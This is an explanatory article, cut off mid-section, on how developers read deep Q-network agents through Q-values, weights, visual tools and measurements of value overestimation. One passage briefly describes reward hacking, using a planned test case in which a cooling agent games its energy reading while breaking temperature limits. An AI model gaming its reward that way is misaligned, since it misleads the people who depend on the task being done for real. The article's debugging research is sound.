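# Explaining Deep Q-Learning Agents to Developers Through Q-Values and Network Weights

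## What a deep Q-network computes and why developers inspect it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation and picks an action. It then receives a numerical reward and a description of the new situation. Deep Q-learning is a standard way to train such an agent. A neural network learns to estimate how much reward will follow each available action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

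Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They trained agents on seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1980s games console, using the pixels on the screen and the game score. The agents outperformed all earlier learning methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three. A revised version in 2015 covered 49 games.

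The estimates appeal to developers trying to work out why an agent misbehaves, because the network assigns a number to every possible action before the agent moves, and a developer can print those numbers. But the numbers don't show which future events they represent or which parts of the screen produced them, and they may be wrong. Interpreting them correctly requires some definitions.

### Returns and Q-values

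A state is the information on which the agent acts. A single Atari screen makes a poor state, since a still picture of a ball leaves open which way the ball is moving, so Mnih and colleagues used the last four frames. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards discounted:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

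The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

An agent can learn two functions based on expected return. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses V^π(s) for the state-value function, which gives the expected return from state s when the agent follows policy π. It uses Q^π(s, a) for the action-value function, which gives the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. A Q-value is one output of the action-value function. It depends on the policy, so the same action in the same state can have a different Q-value if the agent will behave differently later.

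The optimal function Q\* gives the highest expected return that any policy could achieve after that first action. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \;\middle|\; s,a \right]$$

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the average is over any randomness in the environment. Given the best achievable value of each action in the next state, the agent would pick the action with the highest value, so the value of the current action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of that best next action.

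A corridor of four cells makes this concrete. From left to right they are a pit, the agent's starting cell, an empty cell and a goal. Entering the pit brings −5 and entering the goal brings +10. Either one ends the episode, and no other move brings any reward. With γ = 0.9, the optimal Q-values in the starting cell are:

- Q(left) = −5, because the pit comes at once and nothing follows it.
- Q(right) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the first step earns nothing and the second reaches the goal.

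The greedy action, the one with the highest Q-value, is to go right. The action gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values, is 14.

The 9 is the return the agent can expect if it goes right now *and goes right again afterwards*. Under a policy that always goes left after the first step, going right has a Q-value of −4.05, because the agent steps back and falls into the pit two steps late (0.81 × −5). A Q-value is also an average, so an action with a 90% chance of an immediate +10 and a 10% chance of nothing would also have a Q-value of 9. Developers can't tell from the Q-value alone whether a reward is certain but delayed or immediate but uncertain. The 9 also applies only to an agent that has stopped exploring. If the agent picks a direction at random one step in ten, the return it can expect after going right drops to about 8.9.

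### How deep Q-learning trains the network

For a corridor, a table with one entry per state and action would do. Classical Q-learning fills in such a table by nudging each entry towards the reward plus the discounted best entry of the next state. No table can hold a row for every possible set of four Atari screens, and a table carries nothing over from one screen to a similar one. Deep Q-learning replaces it with a Q-network, a neural network that takes a state and outputs one estimated Q-value per action. Training then repeats a short cycle:

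1. The network computes a Q-value for every action in the current state.
2. With a small probability ε the agent takes a random action. Otherwise it takes the greedy one.
3. The agent stores what happened (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay memory.
4. The algorithm draws a random batch of stored transitions and computes a target for each.
5. It adjusts the network's weights slightly, so that each estimate moves closer to its target.

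The target y has the form of the Bellman equation, and the loss is the squared distance from it:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-), \qquad L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\right]$$

The symbol θ stands for the weights being trained, and θ⁻ for the weights of the target network, an older copy of the same network. When a step ends the episode, the target is just the reward.

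In the corridor, all estimates start near zero. When the agent first steps into the goal, the target for going right in the empty cell is 10, and that estimate starts to rise. The target for going right in the starting cell is 0.9 times the best estimate for the empty cell, which is still close to zero. The starting cell's estimate approaches 9 only as the empty cell's approaches 10. Values spread backwards from the rewards one step at a time, so a developer who prints them halfway through training will see numbers that are too low because the effect of the rewards has not fully reached them.

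Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, and the agent's current habits determine what it sees next. An agent that favours going left collects mostly experience from the left of the screen, which then shapes its next habits. Drawing experiences at random from a large replay memory breaks up these runs and lets the algorithm use each experience many times. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely when the developers switched replay off.

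The 2013 algorithm computed its targets with the same weights it was adjusting, so every adjustment also changed the targets. The 2015 version added a target network, a frozen copy that was refreshed periodically. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this keeps the target from shifting with each training step.

Much of the recipe is still in use. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, train their baseline agents with a replay memory of a million transitions and batches of 32, the same sizes used in 2013. They refresh the target network every 2,500 updates and set γ to 0.99. The main changes are in the optimiser (the procedure that turns the loss into weight changes) and the amount of exploration, with ε now falling to 0.01 during training instead of 0.1.

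The loss uses each stored transition as a target only for the action the agent took. If the agent has hardly ever gone left in some state, the network still outputs a Q-value for going left there. That value looks as precise as the others, but it is based almost entirely on what the network learned from other states and actions.

The method is also model-free, meaning that the network maps pixels directly to expected return without predicting the next state. Developers therefore cannot inspect a planned sequence of moves, as they can with a chess program that searches ahead.

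### Weights and activations

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias, counted here as a weight) and passes the result on. Most units in a Q-network are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

For example, a unit with weights 2 and −3 and a bias of 1 computes a sum of 1.5 for the inputs 1 and 0.5, and outputs 1.5. For the inputs 0 and 1, the sum is −2 and the unit outputs zero. These outputs are called activations. Activations change with the input, while the weights change during training and stay fixed once the trained agent acts. A developer can therefore inspect the weights to see what the network applies to every state, or the activations to see how it processed one state.

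The 2013 deep Q-network took a stack of four grey images of 84 by 84 pixels as input. Its first two layers were convolutional, meaning they slid small filters across the image, and had 16 and 32 filters. Next came a layer of 256 ReLUs, then a linear layer with one output per action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. With 18 actions, the network had about 680,000 weights, nearly all of them between the second convolutional layer and the 256 ReLUs. A single input produced about 9,000 hidden activations. The last layer is easy to read because each Q-value is a weighted sum of 256 activations plus a constant, but it is hard to find out what those activations mean.

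Shared weights let the network generalise, but they also make it hard to analyse piece by piece. An update that raises the value of one action on one screen also shifts the values of other actions and screens. The architecture contains little knowledge of any particular game, so whatever an agent has learned about Breakout is in its weights. Mnih and colleagues used the same architecture for every game, but the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

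### The dueling network

Some Q-networks seem to offer the developer a little more to inspect. In many states the choice of action hardly matters. In the driving game Enduro, steering left or right makes a difference only when a collision is near, but it is always useful to know how good the situation is. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore split the upper part of the network into two streams. One outputs a single number V for the value of the state. The other outputs an advantage A for each action, defined as Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), which is how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average in that state. Adding V and A gives the Q-values.

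When a network computes each Q-value by simply adding a state value V and an advantage A, a developer cannot read off separately how good a situation is and how much the choice of action matters. In the corridor's starting cell, V = 9 with advantages of −14 and 0 gives the correct Q-values of −5 and 9, but so does V = 100 with advantages of −105 and −91. Adding any constant to V and subtracting it from every A leaves the Q-values unchanged. Training compares only the sum with a target, so the data do not determine the split.

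Some convention has to settle the matter. The one that Wang and colleagues adopted subtracts the mean advantage:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Big)$$

where n is the number of actions. This makes the split unique, but the stream labelled V no longer estimates the state value. Nagarajan and colleagues spell out why. The bracketed terms add up to zero over the actions, so the average of the Q-values must equal V(s), whatever the network has learned. In the corridor this "value" is (−5 + 9)/2 = 2, and the centred advantages are −7 and +7. An agent that plays well from the starting cell can expect 9. The 2 is what it could expect if it chose its first move by coin toss and played well afterwards, which is rarely what anyone wants to know about a trained agent.

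Wang and colleagues knew this, and they also describe a version that subtracts the largest advantage instead of the mean. It yields 9, −14 and 0 here and keeps the original meanings. They preferred the mean because it made training more stable, and the greedy action is the same either way. In 2015 the dueling design brought large gains on 57 Atari games, but when Nagarajan and colleagues reran the comparison with a modern optimiser and loss, it did no better than an ordinary network. They add that firm conclusions would need more extensive tuning. Dueling networks are still common enough that developers will encounter them, and developers should treat a displayed "state value" from one as an average over actions.

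### What developers want to know

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) divides the uses of explanations of an agent into debugging and human-agent teaming. Debugging includes checking before release that the agent behaves as expected and investigating when something has gone wrong, and is done by developers and researchers. In teaming, people or other agents need to coordinate with the agent while it is working and decide how far to trust it.

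They illustrate the difference with a small grid world in which a trained soldier protects farmers from skeletons. A human playing a farmer needs to know that the soldier is about to cross the bridge so they can move closer to it. The natural measures of success for that explanation are the team's score and how often its members get in each other's way. The soldier's developer wants to know why it left the farmer undefended, whether it will do the same on another map, and whether to change the reward, the training data or the algorithm.

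Q-values help more with some of these questions than with others. They are a good place to start when explaining a single bad move, because they show whether the network ranked the bad action first, and by how much, or whether it ranked another action higher and the move was random. Predicting whether the agent will fail elsewhere requires evidence about states the developer hasn't yet inspected, such as Q-values over many episodes or facts about the weights that hold for every input. A developer who knows exactly which numbers led the agent into the pit may still not know which line of the training code to edit.

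Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers too often judge explanations by asking people whether they feel they understand, and propose measuring behaviour instead. In one of their examples, participants study pictures of the soldier's Q-values in various scenarios, then predict its next action in a new one. In other tests, participants identify the agent's overall goal, its next sub-goal, or the change in the state that would make it act differently. Gyevnar and Towers concede that predicting a single action may be of little practical use when an agent takes hundreds or thousands of them to reach a goal. A developer may also predict correctly that the agent will walk into the pit and still have no idea how to stop it. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes scoring explanations by the repairs they lead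 to.

### Wrong values, wrong rewards and unfamiliar inputs

Three kinds of fault can send a Q-learning agent into the pit, and they call for different repairs.

**Wrong value estimates.** Here the reward expresses what the developer wants and the state is familiar, but the network's Q-values are wrong. The value error is the difference between an estimated Q-value and the true expected return. This error may do no harm. If estimates of 15 for left and 29 for right are each 20 too high, the agent still goes right. Errors do more harm when the action gap is small, as it often is in Atari games. Nagarajan and colleagues quote a figure from Wang and colleagues for an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, whose Q-values averaged 15 while the average gap between the best two actions was 0.04. With a gap that small, overestimating the second-best action by a third of one per cent is enough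 to change the agent's move. Some errors are systematic. Taking the maximum over noisy estimates biases the targets upwards, and Double DQN, a variant of the algorithm, was designed to reduce this bias.

The training loss is a poor guide to these errors because it measures the Bellman error, which is the difference between a Q-value and the reward plus discounted next Q-value that it should equal. Suppose the network outputs 18 for going right in the starting cell and 20 for going right in the next one. Since 0.9 × 20 = 18, the two estimates are consistent and the Bellman error in the starting cell is zero, even though both estimates are wrong and the value error in that cell is 9.

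**The reward may be wrong** even when the network predicts the return perfectly. Reward clipping, one of the faults that Rachum and colleagues plan to inject into test agents, began as a reasonable choice. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1 so that the same training settings would suit games with very different scores. They noted that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. If the corridor's pit were replaced with a small treasure worth +1, going left would be worth 1 and going right would be worth 9 under the true rewards. With clipped rewards, left would still be worth 1 but right would be worth only 0.9, so a perfectly trained agent would go left, away from the goal.

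A badly chosen discount factor has much the same effect. At γ = 0.3, another fault on the list, a treasure of 10 that lies three steps away is worth 0.9, so the agent chooses an adjacent treasure of 1. Reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way the developer did not intend, is a fault of the same kind. In one planned case, a data-centre cooling agent keeps switching its settings back and forth to lower the current energy reading while breaking the temperature limits over time. Comparing predictions with results will not expose these faults if both use the faulty reward. For example, the agent that chooses the small treasure correctly predicts a return of 1.

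**Inputs unlike the training data.** A Q-network outputs a value for every action in any state, and the output doesn't show whether the state is new. Suppose the goal was always to the right during training, and the agent then starts in a mirror-image corridor with the pit on its right. If the network learned to associate high values with moving right rather than with seeing the goal, it will still output about 9 for right, and the agent will step into the pit. Rachum and colleagues list more realistic examples, including a cooling agent trained on summer weather and used in winter, a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, and traffic lights trained on off-peak demand and used at rush hour. They note that the code has no bug in the winter and rush-hour cases.

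These faults can overlap. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings usually has wrong value estimates as well, and a developer may be unable to tell the two faults apart from a single printout. The distinction matters when the developer chooses a fix. More training on the same data may well correct a poor estimate, but if the reward favours the wrong behaviour, it only makes the agent better at earning that reward. More training on July records also cannot teach a cooling agent about winter.

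## Drawing Q-values across a driving task

A printout of Q-values covers only one state, but in a small enough task, a developer can draw the Q-values of every state and look for places where they make no sense. *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack* (Groß, Klauck and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that does this for a simple driving task. The tool is meant to let engineers judge whether a trained policy is safe to use and find where it needs more training.

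### The task and the network

Racetrack is a common benchmark for planning under uncertainty. Its map is a grid of road, wall, start and goal cells, and the agent must drive a car to a goal without hitting a wall. A state is the car's position and velocity, each with a horizontal and a vertical part. The agent can accelerate by one unit in any of eight directions or keep its velocity, so it has nine actions. A car that is moving two cells right per step and accelerates up and to the right will next move three cells right and one cell up. The road is slippery, so an acceleration sometimes has no effect, which makes late braking risky.

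The Q-network receives 15 numbers: two for position, two for velocity, eight for the distance to the edge of the track in different directions, and three for the distance to the nearest goal. Maze, the largest of the three test maps, has 606 free cells and, with speeds of up to five cells per step in each direction, 121 possible velocities, which gives about 73,000 states. Groß and colleagues computed the Q-values of ten policies for all these states in 3.2 seconds on a desktop computer. The board game Go, by comparison, has about 10^171 states.

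Even in Racetrack, one picture can't show every state. The user chooses which velocities to display, and a map for a single velocity covers less than 1% of the states in Maze.

### Three symbols for one state

The tool offers three glyphs, small symbols that encode data. The Chosen Action glyph is a drop whose tip points in the direction of the greedy action. Its colour also shows the direction, and is black if the greedy action is to keep the velocity.

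The Directional Aggregation glyph is a similar drop, but it points in a weighted average of all the accelerations. The weights ω come from the nine Q-values q, divided by 100 and clamped so that nothing falls outside the range from −1 to 1:

$$\omega_i = \mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\frac{q_i}{100},\,-1,\,1\right), \qquad \vec d = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} \omega_i\,\vec a_i$$

Here a is the acceleration for each action. An action with a negative Q-value pushes the drop the opposite way, and a longer drop means a stronger overall tendency.

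The Q-Glyph shows all nine Q-values. A ring in the centre represents keeping the velocity, and eight spikes around it represent the accelerations. Spikes point outwards for positive Q-values and inwards for negative ones. Colour also shows the value, and a grid pattern marks the highest.

The averaging in the second glyph can mislead because keeping the velocity means an acceleration of zero, so its Q-value adds nothing to the sum. If the network outputs 95 for keeping the velocity and −100 for each of the eight accelerations, their terms cancel out and the drop shrinks to a black dot. Nine equal Q-values produce the same dot, so a developer needs the Q-Glyph to distinguish a strong preference for keeping the velocity from no preference.

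The user can compare policies by stacking their glyphs in the same cell. Clicking a glyph runs the policy from that state and draws the car's path, with a Q-Glyph at each step.

### What the user study measured

Groß and colleagues recruited 20 people who already knew about reinforcement learning and neural-network training. They chose correct answers 84% of the time on multiple-choice questions about single policies, such as where a policy was weak or undecided.

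The participants then compared policies. When they looked for regions that had got worse with more training, they identified 80% of the suggested regions correctly, and 95% of their answers were correct when they searched the map themselves. Asked to pick the best of nine discount factors, 43% chose 0.95 and 38% chose 0.99, both of which Groß and colleagues considered good options. These shares can't come from 20 single answers, since each would count for 5%, but they would fit nine and eight answers out of 21. The participants also found differences in quality between policies trained with different random seeds.

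Groß and colleagues report no comparison group that worked without the tool. Their results show that people with the right training can read the pictures, but not whether the same people would have done as well by watching the car drive. The results also don't isolate the benefit of seeing Q-values, and 55% of participants preferred the Chosen Action glyph, which shows only which Q-value is highest. Another 30%, mostly the more experienced participants, preferred the Q-Glyph. Participants had the most trouble with the stacks.

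### Three decisions an engineer might face

Groß and colleagues also worked through three examples of their own, all with pictures of a car at rest.

In the first, they compared the final policy for Maze with a copy saved after 70% of training. In several cells near the bottom of the map, the earlier policy moved the agent towards the goal, while the final one kept it still. The Q-values in such undecided regions had changed only slightly, but enough to change which action the policy chose. They concluded that the engineer should use the earlier copy.

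A developer can tell from the picture alone that standing still is an error. If a car at rest keeps its velocity, it is in the same state at the next step, so a greedy policy picks the same action again and the car never leaves. Whether the earlier policy is better overall also depends on what it does at speed. To judge that, a developer needs success rates from many runs. Perspicuous Computing's *TraceVis*, the tool that Groß and colleagues extended, can display these as probabilities of reaching the goal or crashing.

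The second example was the choice of the discount factor. On Maze, the agent began to learn only at γ = 0.65, and then only for cells in two columns, because discounting shrinks distant rewards. A reward of 100 for reaching a goal 20 steps away is worth 0.02 with γ = 0.65, 36 with γ = 0.95 and 82 with γ = 0.99. Both 0.95 and 0.99 looked good on the map, so Groß and colleagues examined two cells in a dead end to decide between them. The greedy action led out, but the Q-values of the other accelerations barely differed, and the team chose 0.99.

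Small differences are weak evidence here, because a perfect network would produce them too. Suppose one action reaches the goal after a delay of 20 steps and another after 21. The correct Q-values differ by 1.8 at γ = 0.95 but only 0.8 at γ = 0.99. At delays of 60 and 61 steps, they differ by 0.2 at γ = 0.95 and 0.5 at γ = 0.99, so the higher discount factor now gives the larger gap. A developer who compares gaps between two discount factors is therefore partly measuring the distance to the goal.

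The third example used two random seeds on River, a map with several goal lines. With one seed, the agent found the upper-left goal first during training and later drove there even from cells with a closer goal, sometimes going backwards. With the other seed, the agent generally headed for the nearest goal but stood still in some cells. An average score might hide the difference between these two faults, but the Q-value drawing makes it obvious. The drawing shows only the first agent's detour, and the explanation that it found one goal first comes from its training history.

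### Values that no return could reach

The rewards in these experiments lie between −100 and 100, and Groß and colleagues state that true Q-values must lie in the same range. This holds if the only large reward comes at the end, when the car reaches the goal or crashes. But a penalty of 100 at every step could add up to −10,000 at γ = 0.99. Their networks output some Q-values below −1,500, so a developer can tell without running the car that these values are off by at least 1,400.

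The standard display hides this because it clamps −1,500 to −100, so a wildly wrong estimate looks the same as a correct prediction of a crash. The user can switch to the full range, which divides every Q-value by the largest absolute value among the policies on display. But if that value is 1,500, Q-values of 90 and 60 shrink to 0.06 and 0.04, and their spikes become impossible to tell apart. A separate colour for impossible values would keep the glyphs readable without hiding the error.

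An estimate of −1,500 for a bad action leaves the greedy action unchanged, so it may not harm the driving. It also doesn't spread backwards through the training targets, because these use only the highest Q-value of the next state. But it shows that the network's outputs can be far from any possible return, and it distorts any statistic that a developer computes from all nine Q-values.

### Why a large gap is not confidence

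Groß and colleagues interpret the Q-values as the network's confidence in each action, and the Directional Aggregation glyph as a sign of how certain the policy is. The problem with this interpretation is that the size of Q-values depends on the units of reward. If a developer multiplies every reward in the four-cell corridor by 100, the correct Q-values in the starting cell change from −5 and 9 to −500 and 900, and the action gap grows from 14 to 1,400. The best policy is still to go right, and the agent has no new information about the corridor.

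Dividing the action gap by the size of the rewards corrects for units, but it doesn't make the gap a measure of certainty. The gap is the network's estimate of how much return the agent would lose by taking the second-best action once and acting well afterwards. If two routes around an obstacle are equally good, the gap between them is zero, however certain it is that both are safe. In the mirror-image corridor, where the agent walks into the pit because it has learned to go right, the network may output a gap of 14 in favor of the wrong action.

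The stacks come closer to measuring certainty. If ten policies trained with different seeds choose the same action in a cell, the choice probably doesn't depend on luck during training. But all ten may still share an error from the reward or the training data.

Small gaps also matter because the next training update may change the greedy action. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared networks before and after a single update, using states from the replay memory. In a Double DQN agent on 15 Atari games, one update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states. They had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of the inventors of deep Q-learning, how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training on Pong, when the agent's play no longer improved, each update still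 changed the greedy action in about 5% of states.

Schaul and colleagues found less churn where action gaps were larger, and using a training method that widens the gaps reduced churn. Their best explanation is that each update is noisy and, in a deep network, shifts the Q-values of all states at once. Churn fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. Most switches were not between buttons that do the same thing, but many still left performance unchanged because games often have several good routes to the same result. Churn also helps agents explore. In many games, agents learned well without deliberate random actions, but performance often collapsed when the researchers removed the churn too.

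Churn is a reason to be careful with the comparison at 70% of training, although nobody has measured it in the Racetrack networks. A map of greedy actions shows the network's choices after a single update, and some cells might change after the next. An engineer choosing between two saved copies can still reject the one whose agent stands still. To conclude that training beyond 70% made the policy worse, the engineer would need to compare several copies saved around each point.

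### Using Q-values to choose which moments to watch

If there are too many states to inspect, a developer can let the Q-values select a few. Two methods from 2018 do this.

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) calls a state critical if its highest Q-value exceeds its mean Q-value by more than a threshold. In such a state, acting at random would be much worse than taking the best action. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) instead measures a state's importance as its highest Q-value minus its lowest. The algorithm runs the agent many times, keeps the most important states and turns each into a short clip with the steps before and after it. In the experiments, each summary had five clips of 40 steps. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids filling the summary with near-identical scenes.

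The two measures can rank the same states in opposite orders, as these invented Q-values for nine actions show:

| Estimated Q-values | Action gap | Highest minus mean | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 80, eight of 20 | 60 | 53.3 | 60 |
| One of 80, seven of 79, one of −100 | 1 | 20.8 | 180 |
| One of 80, seven of 79, one of −1,500 | 1 | 176.3 | 1,580 |

In the first row, only one action is good. In the second, eight actions are fine and one is disastrous. HIGHLIGHTS ranks the second state far above the first, while the critical-state method ranks it below. The third row is the second with an impossible estimate like those in Racetrack, and this value error puts it at the top under both measures. Amir and Amir acknowledge a related weakness, which is that in tasks with many actions, the worst one may be irrelevant because the agent would never consider it.

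The studies of both methods had comparison groups, which the Racetrack study lacked. Amir and Amir asked people to choose the better of two Pac-Man agents after watching clips of each. In their first experiment, 40 participants chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips of the agent's first moves or random clips, but the advantage over random clips was clear for only one of the three pairs of agents. A second experiment with 48 people found an advantage over random clips for all three pairs. Participants' confidence didn't reliably match their accuracy. The agents computed Q-values from seven hand-made features, without a deep network.

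Huang and colleagues ran a study with 60 people and two highway-driving policies that crashed about equally often, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations. Participants who had seen ten critical states of each policy were significantly more willing to take control from the weaker one, while those who had watched a one-minute drive or seen random states were not. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. Huang and colleagues trained their policies with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that encourages random behaviour wherever it barely reduces reward, so the results may not carry over to deep Q-learning.

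Both methods depend on the network's Q-values to identify dangerous states. If the network wrongly outputs similar Q-values for braking and accelerating in front of a pedestrian, neither method will select that state. People seem to be poor at noticing such omissions. In a separate study of Pong, Huang and colleagues planted errors in the set of critical states they showed to 72 participants. Participants trusted the policy significantly less after seeing a wrong action, but their ratings hardly fell when a critical state was missing. Amir and Amir also warn that weak agents, which most need inspection, may have Q-values too poor to identify the important moments.

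Later work found further limits. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that two agents of very different ability can look alike in HIGHLIGHTS summaries if they act the same way in the states that both rate as important. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) describes an attempt to use Q-value differences to find states where a different action would lead to a visibly different future. The attempt failed because the agents returned to their original path right after the deviation.

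Summaries also don't have to use Q-values. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) gave a language model written descriptions of 50 episodes and had it summarise the agent's behaviour. Participants preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos and identified agents at least as well from the text as from the videos.

### When the states don't fit on a map

Once Racetrack includes other cars, its Q-values can't simply be drawn on a map of the track, because each position and velocity then covers an enormous number of traffic situations with different Q-values. In *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (2025), Gros, Groß and colleagues trained a deep Q-learning agent on a version with traffic. They wrote that it was "very unclear" how to extend the earlier display of Q-values to traffic. Their new tool instead marks crashes and near-crashes from recorded drives.

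This time they ran a controlled study with 68 students, half using the tool and half using a simpler display of the same drives. The tool made no statistically significant difference when students classified seven given situations, but students who had it gave significantly more correct answers, and explained them better, when they had to find examples themselves. The best controlled evidence from this line of work is therefore for a tool that shows what the car did, without Q-values.

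Without a map, a developer cannot check coverage. On the Racetrack grid, a strange glyph stands out from its neighbours, and the developer can work through every cell and velocity. With a selection of clips, the developer has no neighbours to compare each clip against and cannot tell what was left out.

Recent tools that draw every Q-value do so for small grids and tables. *RLLBC-Lib* (2026), a teaching library, shows each Q-value in a grid world as a number and a colour. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) divides each cell of a five-by-five grid into four coloured triangles, one per action, and records whether each move was greedy or random.

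Jueng used the grid to show that even a complete picture may not identify the fault. The goal gives a reward of +10, and the pits normally give −10. When he changed the pit reward to +5, the agent dived into pits because it hadn't explored enough to find the best policy, which was still to go to the goal. At +20, diving into pits was the best policy, so the reward was at fault. The agent's behaviour looked the same in both cases, and Jueng could tell them apart only because the grid is small enough to compute the best policy exactly.

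For larger tasks, a developer can change one thing about a state and see how the estimate changes. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) does this in Crafter, a survival game, and finds that the items an agent carries strongly affect its predicted return. That agent estimates only the value of a state, so the method can't show how the change affects its choice between actions.

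*Digi-Q* (2025) makes that comparison for agents that operate the screen of a device. It shows how much better or worse each action is than the estimated value of the state, next to human judgements of whether the action made progress. In one version of the network, the Q-values hardly changed with the action. Another version distinguished between actions in general but not between clicks on different parts of the screen. A developer can find either fault by comparing the Q-values of a few actions in a single state.

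## Comparing predicted values with real returns in Atari games

A Q-value is a prediction, so a developer can test it by letting the agent play on and adding up the discounted rewards. The first papers on deep Q-learning reported predictions without this test. When DeepMind researchers ran it in 2015, the predictions were too high in every game they tested.

### The value traces of 2013 and 2015

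Mnih and colleagues plotted the predicted value over 30 frames of Seaquest, a submarine game. The value jumped when an enemy appeared on the left of the screen, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell to roughly its starting level after the enemy disappeared.

The 2015 version added two more traces. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the value was about 17 while the agent cleared the lowest bricks. It reached about 21 just before the ball broke through to the top, and passed 23 once the ball was bouncing above the wall and clearing bricks by itself. In Pong, all actions had values of about 0.7 as the ball approached. When the agent began moving its paddle up to meet the ball, the value of "up" stayed high and the value of "down" dropped to −0.9, because moving down would have lost the point.

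These traces show that the network's outputs change with the right events, but not whether the size of those outputs is correct. Training clipped rewards to 1 and used γ = 0.99, so a value of 17 in Breakout would be correct if the agent kept breaking a brick about every six steps. A curve of the same shape centred on 34 would look just as sensible. The predicted value of −0.9 for "down" is also untested, because the agent pressed "up".

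Mnih and colleagues used predicted values to monitor training. They collected a fixed set of states with a random policy and tracked the average of the highest Q-value in each. This average rose smoothly while the game scores fluctuated, and they took the smooth rise as a sign that training was stable. But the average would also rise if the agent stopped improving and the estimates drifted upwards.

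### Measuring the gap

The missing comparison came from van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. They trained agents with the 2015 settings for 200 million frames per game, about a week on one graphics processor. At regular intervals, they ran an evaluation phase of T = 125,000 steps and averaged the highest Q-value over the states the agent visited:

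$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a Q(S_t,a;\theta)$$

The paper prints argmax here, which would return an action instead of a value. The true value is the average discounted return from every state that the best policy from training visited over several episodes. If the estimates had no bias, they would match the true value at the end of training.

The original deep Q-network (DQN) algorithm overestimated values in all 49 games, by varying amounts. Published curves cover six of the games, with six random seeds each. In Alien, Space Invaders, Time Pilot and Zaxxon, the estimates ended well above the true values. In Wizard of Wor and Asterix, the estimates grew so much that they are plotted on a logarithmic scale, and the agents' scores fell as the estimates rose.

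The baseline probably makes some of these errors look smaller than they were, because it shows the true value of the best policy saved during training, not of the network's current policy, which the estimates describe. An agent that got worse late in training had lower returns than its best saved copy, so the gap between its estimates and its own returns was wider than the plotted gap.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

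The bias comes from the maximum in the training target. Suppose a state has two actions that are both truly worth 0, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average. But the higher of the two is −1 only when both errors are negative, which happens a quarter of the time, and +1 otherwise:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \tfrac{3}{4}(+1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(-1) = 0.5$$

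With four actions, all the errors are negative only one time in 16, so the expected maximum error is 15/16 − 1/16 = 0.875. For m actions it is 1 − 2^(1−m), which is almost 1 for the 18 actions of a full Atari controller. If the errors are instead spread evenly between −1 and +1, van Hasselt and colleagues show that the expected maximum is (m − 1)/(m + 1), or about 0.33 for two actions, 0.6 for four and 0.89 for 18.

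They also prove that overestimation doesn't require independent errors. If all actions are equally good and the errors add up to zero without all being zero, at least one error must be positive, so the highest estimate is too high. It exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where m is the number of actions and C is the mean squared error over them.

The bias is strongest when the actions' true values are equal or close together. If one action is worth 0 and the other 10, errors of ±1 can't change which estimate is higher, so the maximum averages exactly 10.

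Predicted values can be too high even without random noise in the game, and a more flexible network can make the errors larger. In one experiment without noise, the team gave ten actions equal true values within each state. They then fitted a separate polynomial for each action to exact values at a few sampled states, leaving out different states for each action. The maximum over the ten curves exceeded the true value in almost every state. With one of the true functions, which never exceeds 2, the average error was 0.47 for sixth-degree polynomials and 3.35 for ninth-degree ones. The ninth-degree curves passed through every sample but were less accurate between samples.

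### How the error spreads

Each target includes an estimate for the next state (bootstrapping), so an inflated maximum raises the estimates of the states that lead to it. We can calculate the size of this effect in a simplified example, a long chain of states with no rewards, where every true value is 0. Each state has two actions, both leading to the next state, and each estimate equals its target plus a new error of ±1.

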